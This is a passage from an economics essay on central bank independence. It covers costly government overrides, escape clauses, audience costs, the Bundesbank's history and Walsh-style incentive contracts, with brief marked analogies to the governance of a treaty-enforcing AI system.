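Lohmann's government has the same preferences as society. Real politicians also want to be re-elected, so it is unclear why they would appoint a banker who refuses to stimulate the economy. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) offer an explanation in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*. In their model, voters choose between an incumbent and a challenger, and can roughly judge only the incumbent's competence. A strict central bank keeps down the inflation that a mediocre government tends to cause, which makes the incumbent easier to tolerate. It would also do little to cushion unemployment if the challenger turned out to be worse, so voting for the challenger looks riskier. An incumbent who cares only about winning therefore wants the strictest banker available, stricter than would be best for society.

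Dziuda and Pflueger found that, in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998, a one-standard-deviation stronger price stability mandate was associated with a 7.5 percentage point higher chance of re-election. They describe this result as consistent with their model but do not claim that it proves cause and effect.

The same politicians have a reason to press for looser policy shortly before an election. Ronald Reagan supported Paul Volcker, the Fed's strict chair, and reappointed him in 1983. But Reagan and his team pressed Volcker at least once not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections.

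If governments choose bankers who are too strict, society has more to gain from Lohmann's override in a crisis. But a government would also be tempted to use it before every election, even without a shock. A cost of *c* can deter pre-election overrides only if it exceeds what a politician expects to gain from a short boom. That gain may have little to do with society's loss, which is what the government cares about in Lohmann's model.

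### When nobody is sure where the limit is

A banker must know what the government will tolerate to give way by the right amount. Geraats notes that overrides can actually happen if the government's preferences are uncertain. A banker who overestimates the government's patience will hold out too long.

Uncertainty on the government's side has the opposite effect. In the main version of the model Geraats studies, the central bank observes money market disturbances that the government cannot see. A minister who dislikes the bank's decision can't tell whether the bank is being too strict or responding sensibly to something hidden, and doesn't know what to order instead. The less the government knows, the wider the range of policies it tolerates, even if overriding has no direct cost. Geraats suggests that the Fed protected itself this way when Volcker changed its operating methods in October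 1979. The new "monetary veil" helped keep Congress from intervening while the Fed brought inflation down, which caused heavy job losses.

Secrecy can therefore replace some of the override cost, but it is a bad replacement because it discourages a government from correcting a mistake as much as from interfering before an election. Similarly, states might hesitate to switch off an AI enforcer whose reasoning nobody could follow, because they could not tell whether it had made a mistake, which would leave a faulty system running. Geraats was writing about central banks, so applying the argument to AI is an extrapolation.

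*Accounting for Credibility* (Bocola, Chaumont and colleagues, 2026) models an economy that moves between periods when monetary policy keeps to its commitment and periods when the government's budget authorities interfere with it, and uses the model to interpret the history of Colombia, Chile and the United States. The economist Leonardo Melosi, interviewed in Moore's *Central Bank Autonomy Needs Fiscal Discipline*, expects heavily indebted governments to put the most pressure on central banks after supply shocks, when higher interest rates make the debt more expensive just as people are asking for stimulus. If that is right, an override that was costly enough to protect a central bank when public debt was low might not be costly enough after the debt has doubled.

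### Self-fulfilling expectations

The most damaging criticism of costly overrides came from the study of exchange rates. In the European Monetary System of the 1980s, governments promised to hold their currencies at fixed rates against each other, but an escape clause let them change those rates under stress if they accepted some political damage. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) asked whether such a clause would work as its designers hoped.

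In Obstfeld's model, workers agree wages before they know whether the government will devalue. Devaluing after a bad shock lowers real wages and protects jobs, but it also causes inflation, and the government incurs a fixed penalty. Obstfeld calculated the best rule society could write for when to devalue, then set the penalty so that a government free to decide for itself would follow the same rule.

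The difficulty is that the government's decision depends on what workers expected. If they expect the exchange rate to hold, they accept moderate wages, and the government devalues only after an extreme shock. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Holding the rate would then put many of them out of work, so the government accepts the penalty and devalues after a much milder shock, as the workers expected. The same penalty can thus result in two or more outcomes, each of which confirms the expectations that led to it. Economists call these multiple equilibria.

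Obstfeld calculated four examples, varying the share of each shock that the government would offset under full discretion and the size of the distortion *k* that tempts it to cause inflation. He measured the loss in each example by how much larger shocks would have to be under an ideal commitment to do the same harm. A loss of 100% means the outcome is as bad as the ideal commitment would be if shocks were typically twice as large.

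| Share of shocks offset | Distortion, *k* | Loss in the best equilibrium | Loss in other equilibria | Loss with an irrevocably fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0075 | 26% | none exist | 41% |
| 90% | 0.0075 | 137% | 150% | 216% |
| 90% | 0.015 | 190% | 265% | 216% |
| 75% | 0.015 | 87% | 240% and 329% | 100% |

In every row, the best outcome with an escape clause beats an irrevocably fixed rate. But in the last two rows society may end up in a much worse equilibrium than under the fixed rate, and nothing in the design of the penalty prevents this. Surprisingly, the last row has an additional bad equilibrium even though the government there is more averse to inflation than in the row above. In the worst case, people expect inflation of 4.4% per period, almost the 4.5% they would expect with no commitment.

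Obstfeld thought Italy might have been in a bad equilibrium at the end of the 1980s. It had not devalued recently, but in 1989 its unemployment rate was 12%, against a European Community average of 9.6%, and its labour costs were rising more than twice as fast as the average. Interest rates on its short-term government debt were well above those in France and Germany. Wage bargainers and lenders seemed to be allowing for a devaluation. Obstfeld admitted that Italy's large public debt might partly explain this.

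He wrote that if the risk of a bad equilibrium is serious, it might be best to make the cost of devaluing prohibitive. Supporters of an almost impossible override reach the same conclusion by different reasoning.

### Replies to Obstfeld

One reply is that the danger depends on circumstances. Only one equilibrium exists in the first row of the table, where the temptation is small and the government offsets only half of each shock. Countries differ in both respects, and Obstfeld was unsure where real governments lie. He considered a determined inflation fighter who would accept three years of unemployment two points above normal to reduce inflation permanently from 1% to zero. This implies offsetting about 74% of each shock, close to the last row of the table, if the policymaker faces no distortion, but only about 50% if the distortion is 0.01.

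Another reply is that accommodation makes policy change gradually. In Obstfeld's model, the government either leaves the exchange rate alone or incurs a penalty and changes it by as much as it likes, so a small change in expectations can have a large effect. Lohmann's central banker gives way only as far as necessary. In the illustration with χ at 1, a rise of one point in expected inflation never raises actual inflation by more than half a point, whatever the shock or the value of *c*. Expectations of higher inflation therefore cannot be fully self-fulfilling, and only one level of expected inflation is consistent with how the banker behaves.

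This reply is deduced from the simplified model, not a published result. It works only while the banker keeps giving way. If the banker refuses on principle or misjudges the government's patience, the government overrides the banker and inflation jumps to the government's preferred rate. Expectations of an override could then become self-fulfilling. A costly override seems safest when the independent body is willing to give way and everyone knows roughly how much it must concede.

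A more elaborate penalty, such as one that grows with the size of the devaluation, might also help. Obstfeld doubted this, because choosing the right scale would require more detailed knowledge of the economy than anybody has. He also insisted that the penalty fall on the policymaker personally, for example as a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. If an override harms the whole country as much as it harms the minister who orders it, the minister still weighs only that year's harms and benefits and ignores the effect on what people expected beforehand.

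Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, also treat credibility as a matter of degree. In their model, the central bank makes good plans but abandons them with a fixed probability that the public knows, which lets them study small improvements in credibility. But a promise in this model is as likely to fail in a quiet year as in a crisis, so the model cannot show the main benefit of Lohmann's override, which is that the promise fails when keeping it would do the most harm.

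### The value of waiting

Lohmann's government fixes *c* once, at the start, but real governments can also delay binding themselves. In *Commitment as Irreversible Investment*, Haubrich and Ritter (1992) first made their case for waiting by comparing an irrevocable rule to an irreversible investment, such as a factory its owner could never sell.

In their simplest example, a regulator can be weak and bail out failing banks, or can commit permanently to being tough. Times are good today, and next period they are equally likely to be good or bad. In good times toughness is worth 6.2 and weakness 4.2. In bad times toughness could cause a financial panic and is worth nothing, while weakness is still worth 4.2. A regulator who commits now can expect a total of 9.3, compared with 8.4 for being weak in both periods. The usual comparison of rules and discretion would therefore favour commitment.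 But a regulator who is weak today and decides again next period can expect 9.4, slightly more than with either.

Of next period's possible outcomes, only the losses in bad times affect this decision. Making toughness more valuable in good times would not change it, because a regulator who waited could still choose to be tough then. Haubrich and Ritter call this the "bad news principle", a term from investment theory, and suspect it explains why opponents of rules talk so much about disasters.

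An override clause makes commitment easier to reverse. Haubrich and Ritter later added separate costs for adopting and abandoning a rule to their model. In that model, a government adopts the rule when shocks are small, abandons it when they are very large, and otherwise keeps its existing policy. Two governments facing the same recession may therefore act differently because their existing policies differ. The United States left the gold standard during the Civil War, and a law of 1875 committed it to return by 1879. Haubrich and Ritter think it more natural to describe this as abandoning a rule and later readopting it than as using an exception that the rule had always contained.

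The value of waiting also protects rules already in force. A government that abandons a rule during a recession faces a second penalty to restore it, and the recession may soon end anyway. This makes the government more reluctant to break the rule than the immediate penalty alone would suggest. An override that expires after a few months, as the British one does, removes some of this protection because the old arrangement returns automatically.

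In their numerical examples, Haubrich and Ritter found that raising the cost of abandoning a rule barely reduced governments' willingness to adopt it. A government adopts the rule in calm conditions, when any need to abandon it seems remote, so it gives little weight to that cost. If this carried over to treaties, states might accept a fairly costly override without much resistance when they signed. The result is weaker when shocks are larger, and a state that expects to be caught cheating would presumably give the cost more weight.

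The difficulty of an override also matters as one becomes more likely. Ritter and Haubrich (1996), in *Commitment as Investment Under Uncertainty*, simulated a government that adopts a rule when shocks are smaller than 2 and abandons it when they exceed 3. If the rule is in force and the current shock is 1.5, the government can expect to spend about 4% of the next ten years without the rule. If the shock is 2.5, that share rises to about a third, even though the rule is still in force. If discretion meant 10% inflation and the rule meant none, expected inflation over the decade would rise from 0.4% to more than 3%. Long-term interest rates could therefore rise sharply during a dispute between a government and its central bank, even if the dispute ended without an override.

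All these models assume that somebody has already set how much a government loses by using the override. A statute can require a vote or a published explanation, but it cannot set the size of that loss. Lohmann came to think that most of the loss comes from voters, financial markets and other audiences that can punish a government for breaking its commitment.

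## Where the cost of an override comes from

A legislature that creates a central bank by passing a law can abolish it the same way, so the law alone does not explain why most governments leave their central banks in place. Lohmann looked for other obstacles to an override. An obstacle can be physical, as when a general destroys a bridge so that the army cannot retreat. It can also be practical. A country that uses the US dollar as its money could introduce a new currency, but not within a couple of weeks or in secret, and prices would adjust before the government could surprise anyone. Most central banks have neither kind of protection. Lohmann argues that they depend on audience costs, the penalties that voters, markets or other governments impose on a politician seen to break a commitment.

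### Who punishes an override

Voters can respond to an override by removing the government at the next election. Unions and employers can write higher inflation into wage agreements, investors can move their money abroad, and other politicians can stop cooperating on unrelated matters. In the terms of the earlier models, *c* is the total of these reactions. A government cannot set that total directly, but its choice of institution determines who will be watching.

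An institution also makes a breach easier to recognise. Lohmann gives the example of a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him. Afterwards, the two can disagree about what they promised, which is harder for a couple who said yes in church in front of their relatives. Similarly, a minister can claim that journalists misquoted a promise of low inflation, but can hardly call the dismissal of a central banker a misunderstanding. A clear breach also lets millions of people react at once, which makes the penalty larger. Referees told Rogoff that a government could strip away a central bank's independence whenever it liked. It could, but people would notice, which partly answers the objection.

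### Voters and experts

Voters can impose the heaviest penalty, but they follow monetary policy only loosely. They notice a dismissal or a devaluation because it makes the front page, but few will listen to a long explanation. Lohmann's example is France, which tied the franc to the German mark. After German unification, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, set interest rates to suit conditions in Germany, and they did not suit France. The French government might have been justified in breaking the link, but it had reason to fear that voters would see only a failure to keep up with the Germans.

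Experts such as academics, bank economists and wage negotiators know when a central bank misses a target for money supply growth, and they can judge whether events explain the miss. If so, they need not react. Such a miss is an excused defection, a departure from a commitment that the audience recognises as justified and does not punish. But there are too few experts to swing an election.

In Lohmann's 1992 model, *c* was the same in every year. With a well-informed audience, it could be high for a rate cut before an election and close to zero in a real emergency. The numbers used earlier suggest that such an audience would have to judge how far a government went as well as whether it had a reason to act. Take Rogoff's banker with ε = 2, whom nobody can override in normal times, and suppose that experts forgive any override after a shock below −2, which happens in about 2% of periods. The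 government then sets whatever inflation it prefers, which brings back some of the inflation bias and raises society's expected loss slightly, from 1.736 to 1.744. If experts instead forgive only the inflation that the ideal rule would allow after such a shock, the loss falls to 1.730. This calculation is an illustration and not Lohmann's own, and the differences are tiny because such shocks are rare.

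No single audience has both the power of voters and the knowledge of experts, so Lohmann recommends combining several. This is easier in Belgium, where the economy is so small and open that exchange rates are front-page news and voters understand them fairly well. A fixed exchange rate would attract far less attention in a large country that trades little.

### A part designed to break

Even a well-chosen audience will sometimes punish the wrong thing, because nobody can foresee every situation. *Sollbruchstelle* (Lohmann 2000) borrows a German engineering term for a part that designers deliberately make weaker and cheaper than the rest of a machine. Like an electrical fuse, the part breaks first under stress, which spares the expensive parts, and it is quick to replace.

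If a monetary institution built this way stopped working, only a small, repairable part of it would fail. The gold standard was not built this way, because its rule was so simple that governments had no minor part to give up. They could and did leave it, but leaving greatly damaged their economies. Section 19 of Britain's Bank of England Act might serve as such a minor part, since an order under it leaves most of the Act in force, though Lohmann does not discuss it.

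### The Bundesbank

Lohmann's main example is the Bundesbank, which set German interest rates until the euro began in 1999. Several groups watched it, and each cared about something different.

From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a yearly target for the money supply, to restrain the inflation expectations of people negotiating wages. It regularly missed the target and each time explained why to the experts who followed it closely. According to Lohmann, its reputation did not suffer. This is good evidence that experts can forgive a central bank, but weaker evidence that they would forgive a government for overriding one, because the Bundesbank had no election to win and its excuses were easier to believe.

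The governments of the German states took little interest in inflation but a great deal in the Bundesbank's structure. They appointed most of the members of its council, and any change to the Bundesbank law needed the acquiescence of the upper house of parliament, which they controlled. A federal government that wanted to centralise the system therefore had to bargain with them. It did so before 1957, when the Bundesbank replaced a fully decentralised predecessor, and again before 1992, when the eastern states joined the system after unification. Both times the federal government got roughly what it wanted, after delays and some political damage, without disturbing the economy. Lohmann sees this as an example of a breakdown that harmed politicians but hardly affected the public.

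Lohmann also holds that the general public played no role in either debate. Berger and de Haan (1997), in *A State Within the State?*, give a different account of the 1957 law. In March 1956, with an election due the following year, the central bank announced that it would raise interest rates. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government suspended the decision for eight days, the legal maximum. In May the bank raised rates with the open support of Adenauer's own ministers of finance and economic affairs. Adenauer then promised a meeting of industrialists in Cologne's Gürzenich hall that he would discipline both ministers and the bank. Almost every German newspaper, the financial sector and even small-business groups sided with the bank, and Adenauer gave in by the end of the month. Berger and de Haan conclude that public opinion did more than anything else to restrain Adenauer's wish to control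 monetary policy, although they give the unresolved dispute over federalism more credit for saving the bank's autonomy.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The public reacted to a loud quarrel and probably paid little attention to the legal details that followed. The new law let directors chosen by the federal government vote on the bank's council, and Adenauer used it to appoint a new president. He could have added enough directors for a majority but did not, so he gained only part of the influence he had wanted.

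Public support was also less dependable than the Gürzenich affair suggests. In 1965 Ludwig Erhard's government increased spending before an election. The Bundesbank blamed this for rising inflation but struggled to persuade voters and interest groups. It raised interest rates anyway, once by a vote of ten to nine.

Party politics may also have weakened the protection that state governments gave the Bundesbank. In *Comment on Susanne Lohmann*, Vaubel defends the hypothesis that the money supply grew faster before an election if the federal government's party had a majority on the bank's council, and argues that Lohmann's analysis is not well suited to testing it. If Vaubel is right, the states protected the bank best when the opposition governed enough of them to prevent such a majority. Berger and de Haan cite other research that found no partisan influence on how the bank used its instruments.

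### Copying the statute without the audience

Countries that set up a central bank often copy a successful one, and the Bundesbank influenced the design of the European Central Bank. Lohmann warns that a country can copy a statute but not the people who would punish a government for ignoring it. According to an essay from before the euro began, available from AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, German governments could ultimately hold the Bundesbank to account, but no European government would exist to do the same for the new bank. The treaty that governs the European Central Bank is hard to amend, which may make up for a weaker threat of public punishment.

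Lohmann expects audiences to be strongest in mature democracies, which have many independent centres of power and people with different interests and knowledge. Elections alone may not be enough. The political scientist Slantchev argues that voters' ability to impose audience costs depends on laws that protect the media from political manipulation.

Party colleagues are another possible audience. In *Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied democracies from 1991 to 2020. They found that governments whose parties centred on the leader were more likely to press the central bank publicly, nearly always for looser policy, and to start legal changes that reduced its autonomy. Adenauer's ministers had enough standing of their own to oppose him, but loyalists who owed him their careers might have lacked it.

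### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in difficulty if their governments promise to stabilise the economy. Private banks take note of these promises, and often wait for the IMF to approve a plan before making larger loans of their own. Even so, borrowing governments have a very poor record of keeping them.

Lohmann suggests that many of the broken promises are excused defections, like the Bundesbank's missed targets, but thinks it may matter more that nobody with enough power pays close attention. Voters in rich member countries know little about the IMF's work, so their governments care little about it. Investors care about profits, not about how people in the borrowing countries fare.

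The first explanation makes the theory hard to test. If a kept promise is evidence of audience costs and a broken one is evidence of forgiveness, no record could count against the theory. Testing it would require separate evidence about which departures were justified, and Lohmann does not provide this for the IMF.

Some audiences even want their government to break an international commitment. The International Criminal Court indicted the Kenyan politicians Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto. The indictments mobilised some Kenyans in favour of compliance but also mobilised opponents, and the two men successfully defied the court, according to *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Lohmann was not writing about AI, but an AI enforcer could meet the same difficulty. If a state switched off a system that had just imposed sanctions on it, foreign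 governments might object while voters at home approved, and *c* could be much lower than the treaty's drafters intended.

### Measuring audience costs

Audience costs are hard to observe because a government that expects severe punishment for overriding its central bank will not do it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues describe the same problem in research on military threats in *Backing Out or Backing In?*. If a strict central bank helps an incumbent win re-election, as Dziuda and Pflueger argue, a government might also leave the bank alone even if it feared no punishment.

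Comparing open and less visible interference provides some indirect evidence. In data for about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018, SUERF's *Populism and Central Bank Independence* links stronger populist rhetoric to weaker legal independence, but finds that populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a central bank governor early. This fits Lohmann's theory if dismissals attract more attention than changes to the law. But a government also has less need to dismiss a governor if it has already weakened the law or the governor gives way.

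Survey experiments get around the shortage of real cases by asking people to react to invented ones. Levy and colleagues told about 2,200 participants that one country had invaded another. In some versions, the US president threatened to send troops and then did not. In others, the president promised to stay out and then sent them. Support for the president fell in both cases, and fell further after the abandoned threat, so people seem to dislike inconsistency whichever policy it leads to. Their reaction also depends on the issue. In the *Trade Rage* experiment, Americans disapproved when a president threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down.

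### Whether audiences reject bad excuses

Excused defection requires audiences to tell a justified override from a convenient one, and there is some evidence that informed audiences can. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) found that politically motivated appointments of central bank governors raised long-term inflation expectations only when the new governor held unorthodox views on monetary policy. This suggests that people considered the policy an appointment was likely to bring, and not only the politics behind it.

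Experiments suggest that voters may accept almost any excuse, although Lohmann expected them to reject even good ones. When the president in the study by Levy and colleagues cited new information, the penalty for inconsistency shrank, and participants rewarded the president for abandoning a threat. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could each reduce the penalty by describing a retreat as "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump. A politician could give that reason for any decision. Outside a survey, opponents and journalists would probably dispute it, so these results may overstate how easily voters forgive.

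Many voters would also need someone to explain what an override meant. Hayo and Neumeier (2018), in *Central Bank Independence in New Zealand*, surveyed 1,000 New Zealanders in 2016 about the agreement that set their central bank's inflation target. The government could override it for 12 months, but only openly. Only 15% of respondents had heard of the agreement, and 6% could name an inflation rate within its target range. After a short explanation, 36% supported the override power, 33% opposed it and 32% were unsure. People who knew more about the central bank were more likely to oppose the power, and people who trusted the government were less likely to oppose it.

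In the United States, support for central bank independence also depends on who would gain from an override. During the 2024 election campaign, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, asked Americans about the Fed's independence, then told some of them that the president would probably gain power if the Fed became less independent. This raised support for independence by 0.24 standard deviations. Among party supporters, the increase was 0.44 standard deviations for those told that the other side would probably win the election and 0.15 for those told that their own side would. After Trump won, support for independence rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

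Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025) found in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* that political alignment significantly shaped how people saw the Fed. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025) found in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* that trust in the Fed was always highest among supporters of the president's party from 2001 to 2023. That pattern changed in 2025, when Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did after Trump returned to office.

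Even a conspicuous attack may therefore fail to unite the public. YouGov (2026) found in January that 38% of Americans disapproved of the Justice Department's criminal investigation into Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, and 32% approved. Although Americans trusted Powell more than Trump to set interest rates, a president who pressed for lower rates was asking for what 48% of them already wanted. Only 3% wanted higher rates.

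## The case for leaving the goal and the final word to elected government

Nearly half of the Americans YouGov polled wanted lower interest rates, but nobody elects the officials who set them. People who want central banks to be hard to override see this as a strength, while others would leave more to elected government. Some economists think politicians can safely choose a central bank's goal, as long as they leave its daily decisions alone. Some legal scholars go further and argue that somebody voters can remove should have the last word, because interest rates make some people richer and others poorer.

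### How a central bank can be too independent

By 1994 Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela had made their central banks more independent, and many economists admired the Bundesbank. Debelle and Fischer agreed that economies with more independent central banks did better on average, but thought a bank could have too much independence. Their evidence was the sacrifice ratio, the percentage of a year's GDP that a country loses for each percentage point it cuts from inflation. In the disinflation of the early 1980s the ratio was about 3.6 in Germany and 1.8 in the United States. From 1965 to 1993 it ranged from about 2.6 to 3.6 in Germany and about 1.8 to 3.0 in the United States.

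This was puzzling, because people trusted the Bundesbank more than the Fed, and a trusted bank should need a milder recession to bring inflation down. Debelle and Fischer suggest that trust may also have the opposite effect, because wages and prices may respond less to a weak economy when people expect stable prices. Each point of disinflation then costs more output. They also found that recessions in industrialised countries tended to be more costly where the central bank was more independent. The comparison between Germany and the United States covers only three German and four American episodes, so it is weak evidence that independence itself was to blame.

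Debelle and Fischer's conclusion depends less on those figures than on a choice every central bank faces. After an inflationary shock, it can bring inflation down quickly and cause a deep recession, or do it slowly and tolerate inflation for longer. They wanted elected politicians to set a clear goal, and the bank to choose the means and answer for the results, rather than leave that choice entirely to a bank isolated from political pressure. They thought the Bundesbank had the clearer mandate, though it had largely defined that mandate itself, and that the Fed was more accountable. More than two decades later, in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle still thought central banks should choose their instruments but not their goals.

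In the baseline model, χ represents this choice. Suppose a central bank has no inflation bias and a severe recession arrives (*u* = −3). If χ is 1, the bank offsets half the shock, so inflation rises to 1.5 and output falls 1.5 below normal. If χ is 3, it offsets only a quarter, so inflation rises to 0.75 and output falls 2.25 below normal. Economic expertise cannot settle which is better, because that depends on how much people mind inflation compared with unemployment.

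### Walsh's contract

A bank that shares society's goals still has the inflation bias, because it still wants to push output up to *k*. Rogoff's solution was to appoint somebody with different views. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed keeping a banker with ordinary views and changing the banker's rewards. The banker would lose an amount *t* for each unit of inflation, and would therefore minimise

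χπ² + (x − k)² + tπ

Once people have agreed wages, the banker chooses

π = (πᵉ + k − t/2 − u) / (1 + χ)

People foresee this, so they expect inflation of πᵉ = (k − t/2)/χ. If *t* is 2k, expected inflation is zero and actual inflation is −u/(1 + χ). The banker offsets exactly as much of each shock as society would like. With the earlier numbers, society's expected loss is 1.50, the same as under the ideal rule and lower than the 1.74 under Rogoff's banker with ε = 2.

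The contract works because the temptation to cause inflation is the same every year. A banker who wants output to be *k* above normal gains an extra 2*k* from one more unit of inflation, whatever the shock, and the penalty removes exactly that extra 2*k*. Rogoff's banker dislikes each extra unit of inflation more as inflation rises, and so also resists the inflation that would soften a recession.

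Reaching the ideal rule seemed to require a law that listed every possible shock. Walsh's contract avoids this because society only has to observe inflation. Even a banker with private information about the economy will use it as society would want.

In practice the contract would look odd, because a government would have to explain to voters why it was fining the banker for sensible decisions. In the recession with *u* at −3, the banker would rightly let inflation rise to 1.5 and would lose 3 in pay. In an equally large boom, prices would fall and the banker would receive a bonus of 3.

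The simple penalty also assumes that the bank shares society's preferences. If it does not, the contract needs more complicated incentives, according to *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), also by Walsh. Of the arrangements compared in that paper, New Zealand's was the most like a performance contract, with clear procedures for setting targets and holding the bank to account, but it was still untested. European reformers had concentrated on political independence and paid less attention to incentives and accountability.

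### Inflation targets

A government can get much the same result without touching anybody's pay. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, studied a government that gives the bank an inflation target, π*, and leaves it to choose interest rates. The bank then minimises

χ(π − π*)² + (x − k)²

Multiplying out the first term gives χπ² − 2χπ*π plus a constant. If π* equals −k/χ, the middle part becomes 2kπ, which is Walsh's penalty. The right target is therefore below the inflation rate society wants by exactly the inflation bias. With the round numbers, a society that wanted 2% inflation would tell its bank to aim for 1%, and the bank would overshoot by one point on average.

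Svensson accepted that a bank might exceed its inflation target on average and that people might not fully believe in the target, but he thought targets were much easier to introduce than contracts. Targets work less well when high unemployment tends to persist from one year to the next. A target then removes the inflation bias but leaves inflation too variable, so the government would also have to appoint a conservative central banker.

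Targets also depend more than Walsh's contract does on knowing the banker's preferences. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* concludes that the contract serves society better when those preferences are uncertain. In the illustration, a target of −1 is right for a banker whose χ is 1. If the public knows that the banker's χ is actually 2, average inflation will be −0.5, and if the public knows that χ is 0.5, average inflation will be 1. Under the contract, it would be zero in both cases.

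### Who would enforce the contract

McCallum objects in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that Walsh's contract relies on the government to penalise the banker for inflation that the government itself would welcome. In the earlier example, a bank that had promised zero inflation could create inflation of 0.5 and cut that year's loss by 0.50. The contract would then require the government to fine the banker 1. A government with society's preferences would rather waive the fine, and a banker who expected the waiver would ignore the fine. Wage bargainers would expect the waiver too, and the expected loss would return to 2.50.

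*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen 1997) models this objection. The government announces a penalty, people agree on wages, and the government may then change the penalty before the banker acts. Changing it has a "reappointment cost", which grows with the square of the change. In the baseline notation, if that cost has a weight of 1 and there are no shocks, Jensen's equations imply that the government announces a penalty of 2.4 per unit of inflation. This is more than the 2 it needs, because everyone knows it will later reduce the penalty. It then enforces 1.6, and inflation is 0.2. That is much lower than the 1 that discretion produces, but inflation reaches zero only if the weight on the cost is infinite.

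Delegation can do harm when the game repeats every year. A government that sets inflation itself gains 0.50 by breaking a promise of zero inflation, and loses 1 the next year because nobody believes it. It will keep the promise if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this year. With Jensen's contract, the gain from cheating falls to 0.17, but the loss next year falls further, to 0.20, because the contract keeps inflation fairly low even after people stop trusting the government. The government therefore has less reason to protect its reputation, and will keep the promise only if it cares at least 83% as much about next year as about this year.

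### Replies to McCallum and Jensen

Persson and Tabellini, who helped develop the contract approach, replied to McCallum that changing the institution has to be costly only for as long as existing wage agreements last. Kydland, Prescott and Rogoff had earlier made the same argument for slow change. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, explain that political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a contract, reduce the gain from it or prevent it altogether, and give the ECB as an example of credible delegation.

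Others replied that the public can see a change to a central bank's contract more easily than it can judge an interest rate decision. Jensen answered that the models behind this reply assume openness. Obstfeld and Rogoff had raised a similar worry, that a government could secretly compensate a banker for the contract's penalty, in which case the public contract would offer little protection.

Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, notes that Jensen's banker has no reputation of its own to protect. Suppose the banker announces zero inflation and wants people to believe the next announcement too. A government that weakens the penalty then incurs the reappointment cost and gains nothing, because the banker holds inflation at zero anyway. In Rotondi's model, a moderate reappointment cost, with at most half the weight placed on inflation, is enough if the banker is reasonably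 patient and the public expects the banker to resist. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* also finds that delegation can keep inflation at zero in economies too impatient to manage it otherwise.

*How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino 2008) argues that delegation makes governments more willing to bind themselves, even when it is no harder to reverse than an ordinary promise. In the paper's example, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project and is tempted to refuse once the work is done. It can write the promise into law at a cost of *c*, and getting out of it costs *c* again. If everyone knows in advance what the project is worth, McCallum is right, and handing the decision to an official achieves nothing. But if the project's value is uncertain, a fixed promise may commit the government to paying too much for a bad project. An official can reduce the payment in such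 cases, which makes a binding commitment less risky, so the government chooses a higher *c*.

Jensen's result for a single round also depends on how the cost of changing the contract grows. If it grows with the square of the change, the cost of a small change is close to zero, so the government always makes one. Lohmann's *c*, by contrast, is the same for any override. In the baseline model, a banker under Walsh's contract always chooses inflation that is k/(1 + χ) below what the government would like. Cancelling the contract therefore gains the government k²/(1 + χ), or 0.50 with the round numbers, whatever the shock and whatever people expected. Any *c* above 0.50 would protect the contract, even in the recession where a zero-inflation rule needed a *c* above 8. The self-fulfilling expectations that worried Obstfeld could not arise either, because expecting higher inflation would not make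 cancelling more attractive.

This is a deduction from the simplified model, not a published result, and it assumes that the government wants what society wants. A government whose own *k* doubled to 2 before an election would gain 2 by cancelling the contract. Still, the deduction suggests that how large a penalty for override a commitment needs depends partly on how sensible the commitment is, because a mandate that already allows for recessions gives a government less reason to break it.

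The same arithmetic shows a weakness in letting politicians control the goal. A government that raises the inflation target after people have agreed wages gets the same 0.50 as one that orders an interest rate cut. The British chancellor can change the target by letter, so the division between goals and instruments protects the Bank of England only if a sudden change would be embarrassing or would come too late to surprise anyone. Delaying each new target until most wage agreements had expired would protect it better. By extrapolation, states that created an AI enforcer could keep the power to redefine a breach and leave individual cases to the system. A state already found in breach could then escape by getting the definition changed, unless new definitions applied only to later conduct.

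### Tucker's conditions and Morris's objection

The economic argument treats society as a single person with one χ. People disagree about χ, partly because interest rates affect them differently. When rates rise, borrowers lose and savers may gain, while some workers lose their jobs and others find it harder to win a pay rise. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, identifies two transfers, from borrowers to banks and from workers to the owners of capital. Morris, a legal scholar, wrote after the Australian government tried and failed to abolish its power to override the central bank.

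Morris tests central banks against conditions that Paul Tucker, who defends their independence, set out in a 2018 book. Tucker would let a legislature hand power to unelected officials only after public debate. It must be possible to specify the goal, and society's preferences must be fairly stable and concern a serious social cost. A credible commitment to a settled policy must be necessary. The officials must not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, in ways that materially shift political power.

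Morris argues that central banks fail the last condition. They reduce inflation by slowing the economy, which puts people out of work, and their mandates rarely specify how much unemployment is acceptable. Van 't Klooster reads the condition less strictly, allowing policies that create winners and losers as long as the mandate sets out how officials should make such choices. Morris replies that most mandates are too vague to meet even this version. Australia's, for example, listed a stable currency, full employment and general prosperity without ranking them.

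Charles Goodhart, whom Morris quotes, agreed that choosing between competing priorities belongs to democratic politics. But in the 1990s many economists believed that accepting more inflation could not reduce unemployment for long, so there seemed to be no lasting choice for politicians to make. In the baseline model, too, average output is the same whoever controls monetary policy.

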